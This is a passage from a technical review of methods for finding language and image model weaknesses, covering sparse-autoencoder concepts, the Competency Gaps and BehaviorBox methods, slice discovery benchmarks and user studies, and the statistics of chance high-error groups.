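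The annotator also works from a reference solution, which may take a different approach from the tested model's. A geometry question whose reference solution uses trigonometry might be just as easy to solve with coordinates, and a model that makes a mistake with coordinates will then appear to be weak at trigonometry. For benchmarks that supply only final answers, Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o mini's own responses as the reference solutions and acknowledge that these may contain errors. Where they do, the skill phrase may describe a method that doesn't solve the problem.

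## Linking failures to features inside a language model

A skill label records what an outside reader thinks a question requires. Researchers can instead group questions by what is active inside the tested model while it reads them. They then don't have to name the skills in advance, and the groups can follow distinctions that matter in the model's own processing. But a model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers, which researchers first have to turn into properties they can describe.

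### From internal activity to a labelled concept

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. A single number tends to respond to several unrelated things, so it is a poor guide to what a question is about. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rewrites each list as a few active features out of a large dictionary. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, describes two steps, which in slightly simpler notation are

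z = σ(Wx + b) and x̂ = Vz + c.

Here x is the list for one token. The encoder computes a score for every feature, and σ sets most of the scores to zero. One common version keeps only the k highest scores and drops any that are negative. The decoder then approximates x by adding up the directions of the remaining features, each multiplied by its activation. Training adjusts W, b, V and c so that the result, x̂, is close to x even though few features are active.

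Suppose x is (3, 4) and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder scores each feature by the dot product of its direction with x, the scores are 3, 4 and 5. If k is 1, only the third feature stays active, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which equals x. Real dictionaries, like this one, have more features than x has numbers. The one that Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained for Llama 3.1 8B has about 65,536 features.

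Training uses no labels, so a feature is at first just a numbered entry in the dictionary. To label it, researchers collect passages on which it is strongly active and ask a language model what the passages have in common. The feature together with its label is a *concept*.

### Scoring concepts with Competency Gaps

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) uses these concepts to break down benchmark scores. Its method, Competency Gaps, first measures how active a concept is on each question. It averages the concept's activation over all the question's tokens, so that long questions don't count for more. If a concept has an activation of 3 on one token of a ten-token question, 5 on another and 0 on the rest, its activation on the question is 0.8.

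The model's performance on the concept is then an average of its scores, weighted by these activations:

P = Σᵢ mᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ sᵢ.

Here mᵢ is the model's score on question i, from 0 to 1, and sᵢ is the concept's activation on that question. With three questions, the calculation might look like this:

| Question | Activation | Score | Activation × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
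| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 2 | 0.2 |

The concept's performance score is 0.2 / 1.0, or 0.2, although the model got two thirds of the questions right. The third question has no effect on the score because the concept wasn't active on it. The first question has 80% of the weight, so the score depends mostly on that answer.

Spotlight also uses this kind of soft-edged average, but it moves its region to find high losses. The weights here come from a dictionary trained without using the model's scores, so a low score is not just a result of the search having collected errors. But with tens of thousands of concepts to rank, some will still score low by luck.

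Bohacek and colleagues combine several benchmarks by computing P for each one and averaging the results over the benchmarks where the concept is active. Every benchmark counts equally, regardless of its size.

### A weak model or an untested concept

A second formula measures how well a benchmark covers a concept. It divides the concept's total activation in the benchmark by the average total for all concepts in the dictionary. The concept in the example has a total of 1.0, so its coverage would be 2 if the average total were 0.5. For a suite of benchmarks, the method averages the concept's coverage over all of them, counting zero for any benchmark in which the concept is inactive.

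If a concept is never active, its coverage is zero and its performance score is undefined, because the formula would divide by zero. The benchmark then provides no evidence about the model's ability with that concept. Very low coverage is more misleading because it still produces a score. If the three activations were 0.008, 0.002 and 0, the performance score would still be 0.2, but the concept's total activation would be a hundred times smaller. A low score is some evidence of a weak model when coverage is high, but when there is almost no coverage it is mainly a reason to write more questions.

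Bohacek and colleagues use the same cutoff, e⁻⁵ or about 0.0067, for both kinds of gap. A concept whose coverage is below the cutoff counts as missing from the suite, and one whose performance score is below it counts as a model gap. The cutoff makes sense for coverage but is extremely strict for performance. The 0.2 in the example is about 30 times the cutoff, so it doesn't count as a model gap. A model that guessed at random on four-option questions would score about 0.25, so a concept that is active on many such questions will hardly ever qualify. A concept that is active on only one question qualifies if the model gets that question wrong, because its score is then zero.

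The weaknesses they describe come instead from the bottom of a ranking of concepts by performance score, and these concepts don't necessarily meet the formal definition. Their counts of gaps are also hard to reconcile with that definition. For Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, they report more than 10,000 gaps in a dictionary of about 16,384 concepts. If all of those were below the cutoff, the median concept would have a performance score under 0.7%. That is hard to believe on a suite with many multiple-choice questions, so they probably counted gaps by a looser standard.

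### What it found in Llama 3.1 8B

The researchers applied the method to five open models, all small by current standards: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3-4B and a version of Llama trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. Their main suite had ten benchmarks:

- **Factual accuracy:** Vectara and Natural Questions.
- **Mathematics:** GSM8K and MATH.
- **Reasoning:** AGI Eval, LogicBench, Social IQA and WinoGrande.
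- **Social bias:** BBQ and CrowS-Pairs.

For Llama, the whole suite missed 314 concepts, fewer than 1% of the dictionary. They included "The assistant explaining why it needs more information" and "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements". Every individual benchmark except Vectara lacked at least 30% of the concepts, but much of that is harmless, since an arithmetic test doesn't need to cover compliance law. When the researchers asked a language model which concepts could plausibly affect accuracy on each benchmark, it picked 4.9% of Llama's concepts for WinoGrande and 34.5% for Vectara. A gap in Social IQA matters more, because the benchmark tests social reasoning but didn't cover "Instructions about how someone should behave or what qualities to embody".

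The best evidence for the coverage scores comes from checking them against the benchmarks. Using Qwen3-4B's concepts, Bohacek and colleagues found that "compilation" and "computer security" were among the least covered in SWE-Bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. None of its twelve source projects is a compiler or a security tool. In MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, some pairs of historical concepts almost never appeared together, which suggested that the Arab Spring and the Cuban Missile Crisis were missing. A keyword search and a manual review found no questions about either.

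The model gaps are harder to check. Llama's highest-ranked concepts involved programming, data handling and expressions of willingness to help. Its lowest-ranked concepts included "The assistant needs to politely reject or redirect inappropriate requests" and "The assistant maintaining professional boundaries while offering appropriate help", as well as concepts concerning dates, cooking times, palindromes, the addition sign and intuitive understanding. Bohacek and colleagues interpret these results as showing a bias toward sycophancy, a tendency to please the user. They take the match with known weaknesses of language models as support for the method.

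The scores are not enough to support that reading. None of the ten benchmarks measures how well a model refuses requests. A low score for a refusal concept means that the model gave wrong answers when the concept was active, and those questions might have been about logic or stereotypes. Concepts about the assistant's own boundaries were also among the least covered in the suite, so their performance scores may be based on very little activation. For three of the other models, the researchers listed only concepts that were active in at least five benchmarks and on at least 50 questions, but they describe no such filter for Llama.

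A concept can also score low only because it appears in hard questions, as Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge. For the DeepSeek version of Llama, EvalTree identified Vieta's formulas as a weakness on MATH, while Competency Gaps identified "boxed numerical answers in a mathematical context". That phrase may describe the format of hard questions more than a weakness of the model.

### Checks on the scores

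Bohacek and colleagues repeated the Llama analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the questions from every benchmark. The standard deviation was 0.014 for performance and 0.025 for coverage. These figures probably understate the uncertainty, because each rerun shared most of its questions with the others. For a simple average, dropping a random fifth of the data produces only about half the variation that a completely new sample would. On that basis, the uncertainty in performance is nearer 0.03, four times the formal cutoff. A single figure for the whole dictionary also doesn't show how concepts differ, and the scores of rarely active ones are likely to vary much more.

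Another test took the 100 best-performing concepts and removed the 100 questions most strongly associated with them. The median performance score fell by 0.6% on average. Doing the same for the 100 worst concepts raised it by 1.3%. These results were almost inevitable, because the questions with the most weight in a high score are mostly ones the model got right, and removing right answers lowers an average. Groups with meaningless labels would pass the test too. It would have been more informative to compare the drop with the effect of removing the same number of correctly answered questions at random.

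Competency Gaps also compares its method with AutoDetect, a system in which language models write test questions, concentrate on areas where the tested model struggles, and mark the answers. AutoDetect has 116 categories and found Llama weak in 43 of them. The Competency Gaps method flagged 115 of the 116, including 42 of those 43 and all 73 in which AutoDetect found no weakness. For Gemma it flagged all 116. A method that flags nearly every category will include almost all of any list of weaknesses, so this comparison does not support the model gaps it found.

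### Comparing two models with BehaviorBox

*BehaviorBox* uses a sparse autoencoder to find kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another, and it builds the models' performance into the features from the start.

Each data point is a word in its context. A separate network, Longformer, produces an embedding of 768 numbers for each word, and the researchers add the probability that each of the two models gave to that word. They then train an autoencoder with 3,000 features on these lists of 770 numbers, keeping an average of 50 features active per word. Unscaled, the two probabilities would have little influence beside the 768 other numbers, the same problem that Domino and PlaneSpot have to solve for errors. The researchers therefore scale the probabilities up until they account for 70% of the list's total magnitude.

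For each feature, the researchers collect up to 50 of the words on which it is most active. They keep the feature if the two models' probabilities for those words differ by a median of more than 0.1, or if the median difference in log-probability is more than 1, a ratio of over 2.7 between the probabilities. The log-probability rule catches differences on rare words. If one model gives "morrow" a probability of 0.03 and the other 0.01, the difference is only 0.02, but the ratio is 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then describes what the words have in common and checks its description in a second round. The researchers correct inaccurate descriptions by hand and discard incoherent groups of words.

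They compared versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2, another family of open models, on about 80 million words from web pages, code, books, academic papers and Wikipedia. The usual overall measure for this task is perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. The results show how little perplexity reveals about particular kinds of text:

- **Size.** The 13-billion-parameter models had lower perplexity than the 7-billion ones and were better at archaic spellings, dialect and bibliographic formatting. But the smaller Llama was better at predicting tabs in narrative text.
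- **Chat training.** Training Llama 7B for conversation raised its perplexity from 9.9 to 13.9. Even so, 17 of the 26 features that separated the two versions favoured the chat model, including some for conversational phrases and common grammatical constructions.
- **Family.** Llama and OLMo models of the same size differed in perplexity by less than 0.1, yet these comparisons produced the most features. OLMo was better at some separators, such as semicolons and commas, and Llama at quotation marks and tabs.

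The number of features doesn't measure how much better one model is, because a feature may cover a few words or many. Unlike a single model's score, comparing two models on the same words won't single out a group of words that is hard for every model. But it can miss a weakness that both models share.

The researchers used the probabilities to help form the groups and then measured the difference on the same words, so the reported gaps may be too large. As a partial check, they had Llama 13B and OLMo 13B write freely and compared 500 texts from each. They picked eight strings that the features had linked to one model or the other and tested whether that model used the string more often. Six of the eight differences were statistically significant, and three of those, for tabs, "https" and commas, remained significant after a strict correction for running eight tests. This shows that some of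 the features carry over to the models' own writing, but a model that writes more commas isn't necessarily better at placing them.

### Whether the labels fit

With either method, a developer reads the labels rather than the numbers, so the findings are only as reliable as the labels. The usual test gives a second language model the label alone and asks it to predict whether the feature will be active on new passages. Chanin ran this test five times on a standard dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, and the score averaged 0.84, varying by only about 0.004 between runs. The score could still be stable without being valid. Chanin checked several other quality measures against artificial data in which the true features were known, but couldn't check this one that way because artificial features have no meaning in words. The score also barely distinguished dictionaries with similar designs.

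Some labels can be badly wrong even when the average is 0.84. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for the single feature that best identified each of many known properties. One feature separated places in Italy from places elsewhere almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". If that feature had ranked at the bottom in Competency Gaps, a developer who trusted the label might have spent weeks collecting academic citations instead of text about places in Italy.

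A correct label can also mislead if the concept it names only correlates with the property that matters. Another feature distinguished AI-written text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop and human texts with a space.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether autoencoder features improve classifiers that detect a known property from a model's internal activity. Across 113 tasks, average performance fell slightly when they added classifiers based on these features to a set of simpler methods and picked the best on validation data. So a developer who already suspects a particular property has little reason to use autoencoder features to detect it. The result is weaker evidence against Competency Gaps, which is meant to suggest properties that nobody has thought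 of.

### Whether a concept is active when it should be

A feature's label is based on passages where the feature was active, so it can't show which passages the feature missed. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" that detected the phrase in English with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the same texts, its AUC was 0.64, and it wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

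Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how common such misses are. They sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million and tested the 2,061 that passed their filters. For each, they gave a language model 15 passages on which the feature was active, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated it. Most features did well. But of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on the prediction test, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Poor matches between the new passages and the originals don't explain the misses, because people who didn't know where each passage came from judged 79% of the missed passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that had activated the feature.

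About 6% of well-labelled features had poor sensitivity, and the true share may be higher because Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of the features in dictionaries of this size. They left out features that were rarely active and features that stopped responding when the passages were shortened.

Rare features seem to be the most sensitive to rewording. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features stayed active when a text was reworded without changing its meaning. They used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with autoencoders that keep only the k highest-scoring features. Common features nearly always stayed active. Rare ones, active on between 0.5% and 5% of tokens, stayed active 65% of the time when k was 32, but only 50% when k was 128. Many rare features score just high enough to be kept, so a small change in wording can drop them out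 of the top k.

The two studies differ on what lowers sensitivity. Tian and colleagues found that it fell as dictionaries grew and rose slightly when more features were active at once. Huang and colleagues found that dictionary size made little difference and that sensitivity fell when more features were active. Both findings could be right, because the studies used different models and types of autoencoder, and Huang and colleagues' result concerns rare features. Neither study identifies a dictionary size or number of active features that a developer can rely on to avoid the problem.

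If a concept is inactive on some passages about its topic, its performance score can be too high or too low. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions on one topic and the model gets 50 right. If the concept is equally active on 20 of the 100 questions, of which the model gets 4 right, and inactive on the other 80, its score is 20%, although the model's accuracy on the topic is 50%. Missed passages can also make a benchmark appear not to cover the topic, as would happen with a benchmark full of French questions about living rooms if the living-room concept were inactive on French text.

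### Whether another dictionary would give the same concepts

Two autoencoders trained on the same model can learn very different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) kept the design fixed and varied the amount of training data, using an autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens as the reference. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens had a strict one-to-one match in the reference, compared with 29% of those learned from 50 million tokens.

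By that point, the autoencoder rebuilt the model's activity almost as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that the features are the same. More data also did not steadily improve the scores on the label-prediction test. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features. They also discuss somewhat reassuring work showing that different dictionaries can represent similar information overall while dividing it into features differently.

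Bohacek and colleagues repeated the Llama analysis with Gemma's internal activity and dictionary, while still using Llama's scores on the questions. The distributions of concept scores had similar shapes and medians, and some themes recurred. For example, one of the concepts with the worst scores in Llama's dictionary was "Explaining time requirements and duration", and Gemma's list included "Dates and numeric sequences". They fairly describe this agreement as thematic rather than exact, but loose themes are easy to match when each list contains thousands of concepts. A developer can put more trust in a theme that appears with several dictionaries than in a single concept from one dictionary.

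### Failures with no concept

A concept that is missing from the dictionary can't appear as a gap of either kind. Sometimes the dictionary is too small, and one broad concept may combine a kind of question that the model handles well with another on which it fails. Gemma's dictionary, for example, has about a quarter as many concepts as Llama's. A larger dictionary can help, though Tian and colleagues' results suggest that its features may be less sensitive.

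Sometimes the model doesn't represent the property, so a dictionary trained on its activity can't contain a feature for it. For example, a model that has never learned to tell two legal doctrines apart may fail whenever the difference matters, but no feature will mark those questions. Competency Gaps is better suited to cases where a model represents the property but still gets the answer wrong.

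## How reliably the methods find real failures

Measuring how well a method finds blind spots requires knowing which blind spots the model has, and nobody has a full list for a real model. Plumb and colleagues point out that making one would mean measuring the model on every describable group of examples, which isn't practical. Failures are also hard to count, because two entries on a list may have a common source. *HiBug2* (2025), which searches for failures among combinations of automatically generated tags, reports that fixing the failures in one group also raised accuracy on other failing groups that shared some of the same tags.

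When researchers have no list of a model's real failures, they can plant failures in a model and see whether a method finds them. They can also show people the slices that a method returns and check whether the conclusions people draw about the model are true.

### Planting failures in real data

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 tests for Domino from collections that already had detailed labels: photographs of celebrities and everyday things, chest X-rays, and 12-second recordings of brain activity. For each test, they chose something for a model to detect and a narrower group for it to fail on, then altered the data in one of three ways.

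Suppose the model has to detect boats. Removing canoes until they make up only 1% to 10% of the boats would create a rare group. Selecting photographs so that boats tend to appear with something else, such as people in hats, would create a misleading correlation of between 0.2 and 0.8. The model may then miss boats with no hats nearby. Mislabeling 1% to 30% of the canoes would create a group with unreliable labels.

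The researchers trained a model on the altered data and kept the test only if accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on the chosen group than elsewhere. But the model may also do poorly on other groups, and a method that misses the chosen group may have found one of those instead. They therefore also ran tests with simulated predictions, in which they scattered the errors outside the chosen group at random.

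As reported earlier, Domino recovered 36% of the planted groups. The scoring was generous in two ways. It used whichever returned slice best matched the planted group, though a real user wouldn't know which slice that was. It also measured only precision, mostly among the ten top-ranked examples, so a slice could get a perfect score by capturing just ten members of a group of several hundred. Domino also suggests names for its slices, but its ten best phrases for a slice of natural images included the right name in only 49% to 57% of tests, depending on the type of failure.

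Wang and colleagues used the same tests to compare Domino with InfEmbed, which clusters examples by how the training data influenced them. Their averages for precision-at-10 with trained models were:

| Data | Method | Rare group | Misleading correlation | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | Domino | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Natural images | InfEmbed | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Medical images | Domino | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
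| Medical images | InfEmbed | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Brain recordings | Domino | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Brain recordings | InfEmbed | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

InfEmbed is usually better, but on natural images a third or more of its ten top-ranked examples came from outside the planted group. A person looking for what the examples have in common would have to ignore three or four of them.

### Planting failures in synthetic images

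SpotCheck, the test by Plumb and colleagues, also measures how often a method returns slices that aren't blind spots. It generates simple images of shapes that vary in size, colour and texture, and trains a network to detect whether each image contains a square. To plant a blind spot, the researchers pick a combination of features, such as a square and a blue circle, and mislabel every training image that has it. The trained network gets about 99% of ordinary images right and almost none of those in the blind spot. Because the researchers control everything that varies in the images, they can be confident that the network has no other blind spots.

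The test used 100 networks, each trained to have one to three planted blind spots, and let every method return up to ten slices. A returned slice belongs to a blind spot if at least 80% of the slice's images come from that blind spot. A method has found a blind spot if the slices belonging to it together contain at least 80% of the blind spot's images. The *discovery rate* is the share of planted blind spots that the method finds, and the *false discovery rate* is the share of returned slices that belong to none of them.

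For example, suppose a network has two blind spots of 100 images each, and a method returns three slices that don't overlap:

| Returned slice | Images | From blind spot A | From blind spot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 38 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 10 | 50 |

The top two slices belong to A and together contain 83 of its images, so the method has found A. Slice 3's images all come from blind spots, and 83% come from B, which is enough for the slice to belong to B. But it contains only half of B's images, so the method has missed B and has a discovery rate of 50%. If slice 3 had contained 15 images from A and 45 from B, neither share would have reached 80%, so the slice would have belonged to neither blind spot and counted as a false discovery. Merging blind spots like this helps explain why the methods find a smaller share of them when a model has several. False discovery rates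 also rose with the number of blind spots.

The averages over all 100 networks, including those for Barlow, an older method based on decision trees, were:

| Method | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% |

The false discovery rates are lower than a user would see, because Plumb and colleagues counted only as many of the top slices as they needed to calculate the discovery rate, and left out networks where a method found nothing. Someone who read all ten slices would probably find more false ones.

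The researchers repeated the experiment with photographs from COCO, planting blind spots such as "zebras" or "elephants with people" in networks that detect animals. Only 65 of the 90 networks learned all the intended failures, and networks were less likely to learn narrow ones. Discovery rates were much lower than on synthetic images, and Barlow's was only 9%, even though the researchers had lowered both 80% thresholds to 50%. They couldn't calculate a false discovery rate, because a returned slice that matched no planted failure might have been a natural blind spot.

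Wang and colleagues' comparison of InfEmbed with PlaneSpot on SpotCheck is hard to interpret. They ran a version of SpotCheck with only some of the features, but their figures for Barlow, Spotlight and Domino are identical to those in the table above, so they may have copied them from the original paper. They also give an uncertainty of 62 percentage points for InfEmbed's false discovery rate of 15%. This is probably a misprint, because rates between 0% and 100% can't have a standard deviation above 50 points.

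### A benchmark for text

Hardly anyone had tested slice discovery methods on text before *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the DEIM benchmark. The researchers trained three older language models (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) on each of nine text datasets, with tasks such as judging grammar or detecting toxic comments. A slice discovery method uses labelled examples to find regions where a model makes many errors. It then flags new, unlabelled examples that fall in those regions, and the researchers count how many of them the model gets wrong.

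They compared Domino with Edisa, their own variant of it, and with simply choosing the examples about which the model was least confident. The average share of flagged examples that were real errors was:

| Model | Edisa | Domino | Least confident | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63% | 51% | 51% | 31% |
| RoBERTa | 57% | 47% | 50% | 32% |
| ELECTRA | 51% | 38% | 47% | 18% |

This is a fair test because the flagged examples played no part in forming the slices. Domino did no better than the model's own confidence, which requires no clustering. Edisa did better but flagged few examples. On 1,043 sentences from the grammar test, it flagged 38 for BERT, and BERT got 24 of those wrong. If BERT's error rate was about 22%, as the figure for random choice suggests, Edisa caught roughly a tenth of its mistakes.

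DEIM also tests whether a method can recover a known pattern. Hua and colleagues planted sentences that a model had got wrong and that shared a feature, such as negation or a reflexive pronoun, among randomly chosen sentences. On average, Edisa put 59% of the planted sentences in high-error slices and Domino put 54% there, but only 19% of the sentences in those slices were planted. Someone reading the slices would therefore have had trouble spotting the feature. The researchers describe the planted and random sentences as equal in number, but then about half of any random selection would have been planted, so the real mixture probably contained many more random sentences.

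### How planted failures differ from natural ones

Planted failures are often more severe than natural ones. In SpotCheck, accuracy drops from 99% to almost zero, but many gaps that matter in practice are much smaller, and smaller gaps are harder to detect. Repantis and colleagues simulated small audits of 115 to 160 examples, in which a program tested whether each property on a fixed list was linked to errors. The program confirmed a planted failure in about 80% of simulations only when the true gap was at least 36 to 47 percentage points, depending on the audit. When the gap was 15 points, it confirmed the failure in 4% to 10% of simulations.

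Researchers can also plant only failures that they can define, usually with existing labels. Zeng and colleagues, for example, tested EvalTree by planting skills that GPT-4o mini could recognise. A natural blind spot may depend on something that nobody has labelled and that an embedding represents poorly. Training on wrong labels may also leave different traces inside a network than whatever causes natural failures. Plumb and colleagues consider this an open question. They add that in real photographs, a planted failure may differ from what the researchers intended. A network that seems to fail on photographs of elephants with people might fail only on a narrower group of those photographs.

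Results can vary more between planted failures than between methods. Zhang and colleagues report that Domino had a precision-at-10 of 1.00 on Waterbirds and 0.90 on CelebA, two standard tests of misleading correlations. On NICO++, where they planted correlations between objects and their surroundings, Domino scored only 0.24 to 0.27. FACTS, another embedding method, matched Domino on the two standard tests but scored 0.56 to 0.62 on NICO++. On the standard tests alone, the two methods would have seemed equally good and nearly perfect.

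### Checking what people conclude

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether slices helped people form correct hypotheses about which groups a model does worse on. They used no planted failures. Earlier studies had often asked only whether people could describe the images in a slice.

The researchers trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, to detect objects in COCO photographs. They chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each one, they took the top four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four sets of randomly chosen errors, for 60 slices in all. The random sets represented what a developer might do without a special tool.

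Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning each saw 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they saw its 20 top-ranked images, with the model's errors marked in red. They wrote one description that fitted as many of the images as possible, selected the images that matched it, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. Three students described each slice, giving 180 hypotheses.

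The researchers checked each hypothesis by using CLIP, the network that matches pictures with text, to find photographs similar to the description. They looked through the 80 closest and kept up to 40 that really matched, without knowing which method the hypothesis came from or how the model had done on those images. They then compared the model's accuracy on these photographs with its accuracy on the 100 that best matched the name of the object alone. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the gap was more than 20 percentage points. They couldn't find at least 15 matching photographs for 44 of the 180 hypotheses, which left 136.

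Of these hypotheses, 70 (51%) were correct. The share correct was 35% for random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The order stayed the same when the researchers changed the 20-point threshold, and Domino remained significantly better than random errors at every threshold from 10 to 40 points. The tests seem to have treated every hypothesis as a separate observation, although three students described each slice. The differences are therefore less certain than the tests suggest.

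People shown 20 random errors still guessed correctly what made an object hard to detect 35% of the time, so a study that tested only Domino would have credited the algorithm with some successes that people could have had without it. On these figures, Domino roughly doubled the share of correct hypotheses, but more than a quarter of the hypotheses people formed with it were still wrong.

### Coherent slices and disagreement between readers

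Students found the slices from both algorithms easier to describe than random errors. Their descriptions matched an average of 12.9 of the 20 images for Domino, 12.8 for PlaneSpot and 8.8 for random errors. If coherence were a good sign of a real blind spot, Domino and PlaneSpot should have been about equally good at finding real blind spots.

Johnson and colleagues found almost no link between the number of images that matched a hypothesis and whether it was correct. The number of matching images had a rank correlation of 0.08 with the size of the performance gap and 0.06 with correctness, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no consistent trend. Among hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on Domino or PlaneSpot. The comparison included fewer than 90 hypotheses, so the true correlation could be as high as about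 0.3, but a strong one is very unlikely.

Their explanation is the problem that Plumb and colleagues illustrated with zebras. An algorithm that looks for errors may return only the mistakes within a group that the model handles well overall. If a slice showed 20 missed giraffes, all beside fences, every reader might write "giraffes beside fences". But the model might detect 90% of such giraffes, more than the 83% it detected among giraffes in general. The description would fit the slice, but it would be wrong to infer that the model does worse on giraffes beside fences.

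The remedy is to collect the group's successes as well as its errors. Several students said they would have liked to see how the model did on other images that fitted their description. Yang and colleagues designed their tool to label every example that fits a description, whether or not the model failed on it.

Readers also disagreed about what a slice showed. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three gave different ones for 30%. The true level of agreement may be lower, because the researchers counted two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators thought so. Students who disagreed may all have been right, since the examples in a slice can share more than one property and the model may do badly on each. But a developer working alone will usually find only one of the possible explanations, and might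 collect new training data for the wrong group. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could discuss several candidate descriptions of each slice.

### How approximate the checks were

The share of correct hypotheses depended heavily on how the researchers checked them. They tried two alternatives. One kept the same matching photographs but compared them with all photographs of the object. The other also made that comparison, but chose photographs that fitted the full description much better than they fitted the object's name alone:

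| Slices shown | Main check | Compared with all photographs | Different choice of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All | 51% | 37% | 68% |

Whether a hypothesis counts as correct can depend on the comparison set. The model detected broccoli in 58% of all broccoli photographs but in 88% of the 100 that CLIP ranked highest, probably because these tended to show the vegetable clearly. The main check uses those 100 for comparison. If the model was 60% accurate on photographs matching a hypothesis, the gap would be 28 points and the hypothesis would count as correct, even though 60% is slightly above the model's accuracy on all broccoli photographs. The search used to find matching photographs also affects the result. In a small trial with five descriptions, the model's accuracy on matching photographs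 was 47% with the usual search and 30% with the alternative.

In all three versions, Domino did better than PlaneSpot, PlaneSpot did better than random errors, and coherence didn't predict correctness. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the percentages. The percentages may also all be somewhat too high, because the researchers seem to have searched for matching photographs in the same collection that the algorithms had sorted, instead of a held-out set. Some errors from a slice could then have been counted again as evidence for the hypothesis.

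The study covers one small, older image model and everyday photographs that need no expertise to understand. Radiologists reading slices of X-rays might do better than these students because they know what to look for, or worse because the differences are subtler. The results provide little evidence about how well people would interpret a language model's weakness profile, which already includes written descriptions.

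### When a language model writes the descriptions

Later methods use a language model to describe failures. *LADDER* (2024) gives the model the captions or radiology reports that go with a classifier's errors and has it propose hypotheses to test. In experiments with more than 200 classifiers, it did better than earlier slice discovery methods. But in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, whether it did better than Domino again depended on the failures in the test. It scored 0.86 on Waterbirds, below Domino's 1.00, and between 0.32 and 0.54 on NICO++, above Domino's scores there.

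Zhang and colleagues' method, GH-ESD, deals with the problem of the giraffes beside fences more directly, because it tests each description on objects the model detected correctly as well as on those it missed. For example, it rejected "very distant cars" because errors didn't rise consistently as objects fitted that description better, but it kept "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks".

On Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of natural failures, GH-ESD produced 102 descriptions, of which 74% were related to a failing group the experts had defined. Together, the descriptions covered 90% of the groups. HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of tags, of which 36% were relevant, and covered 71% of the groups. GH-ESD's shorter list is more practical for a developer to read. The percentages are less certain, because Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which descriptions were relevant after helping to write GH-ESD's,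 and may have favoured its own wording. No one checked whether people reading the descriptions would reach correct conclusions about the models.

The test also seems to favour failures that are easy to anticipate. GH-ESD's descriptions had a precision-at-10 of 0.62 when drawn from the language model's general knowledge, 0.21 when based on image captions, and 0.73 when both sources were combined. Most of the method's success therefore came from descriptions that the language model could produce without seeing any images. These descriptions are useful because many real failures are predictable, but the main reason to use slice discovery is to find failures that nobody expected.

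In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), an algorithm picks the examples whose membership in a failing group is most uncertain, and a person says whether each one belongs. In tests on toxic comments, this identified the groups about as accurately as training on the full set of membership labels. Because the person has to recognise the group to answer, the method is better at finding more examples of a failure that someone has begun to notice than at revealing a new one.

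## Telling a failing group from a chance result

Anyone who examines enough groups will find some with high error rates, even if the model has no blind spots. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of error on every input, and a developer looks at 200 separate groups of 30 examples. A group contains six errors on average, and the probability that it contains 12 or more, an error rate of at least 40%, is only 0.95%. But the expected number of such groups among the 200 is 200 × 0.0095, or about two, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9905²⁰⁰, or 85%.

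A clear description doesn't show that a group's high error rate is more than chance. If 200 groups are defined by recorded attributes, all of them have clear descriptions, including those that did badly by chance. "Receipts from bakeries", with twice the usual error rate, would look like a real discovery even if it were one of these.

### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

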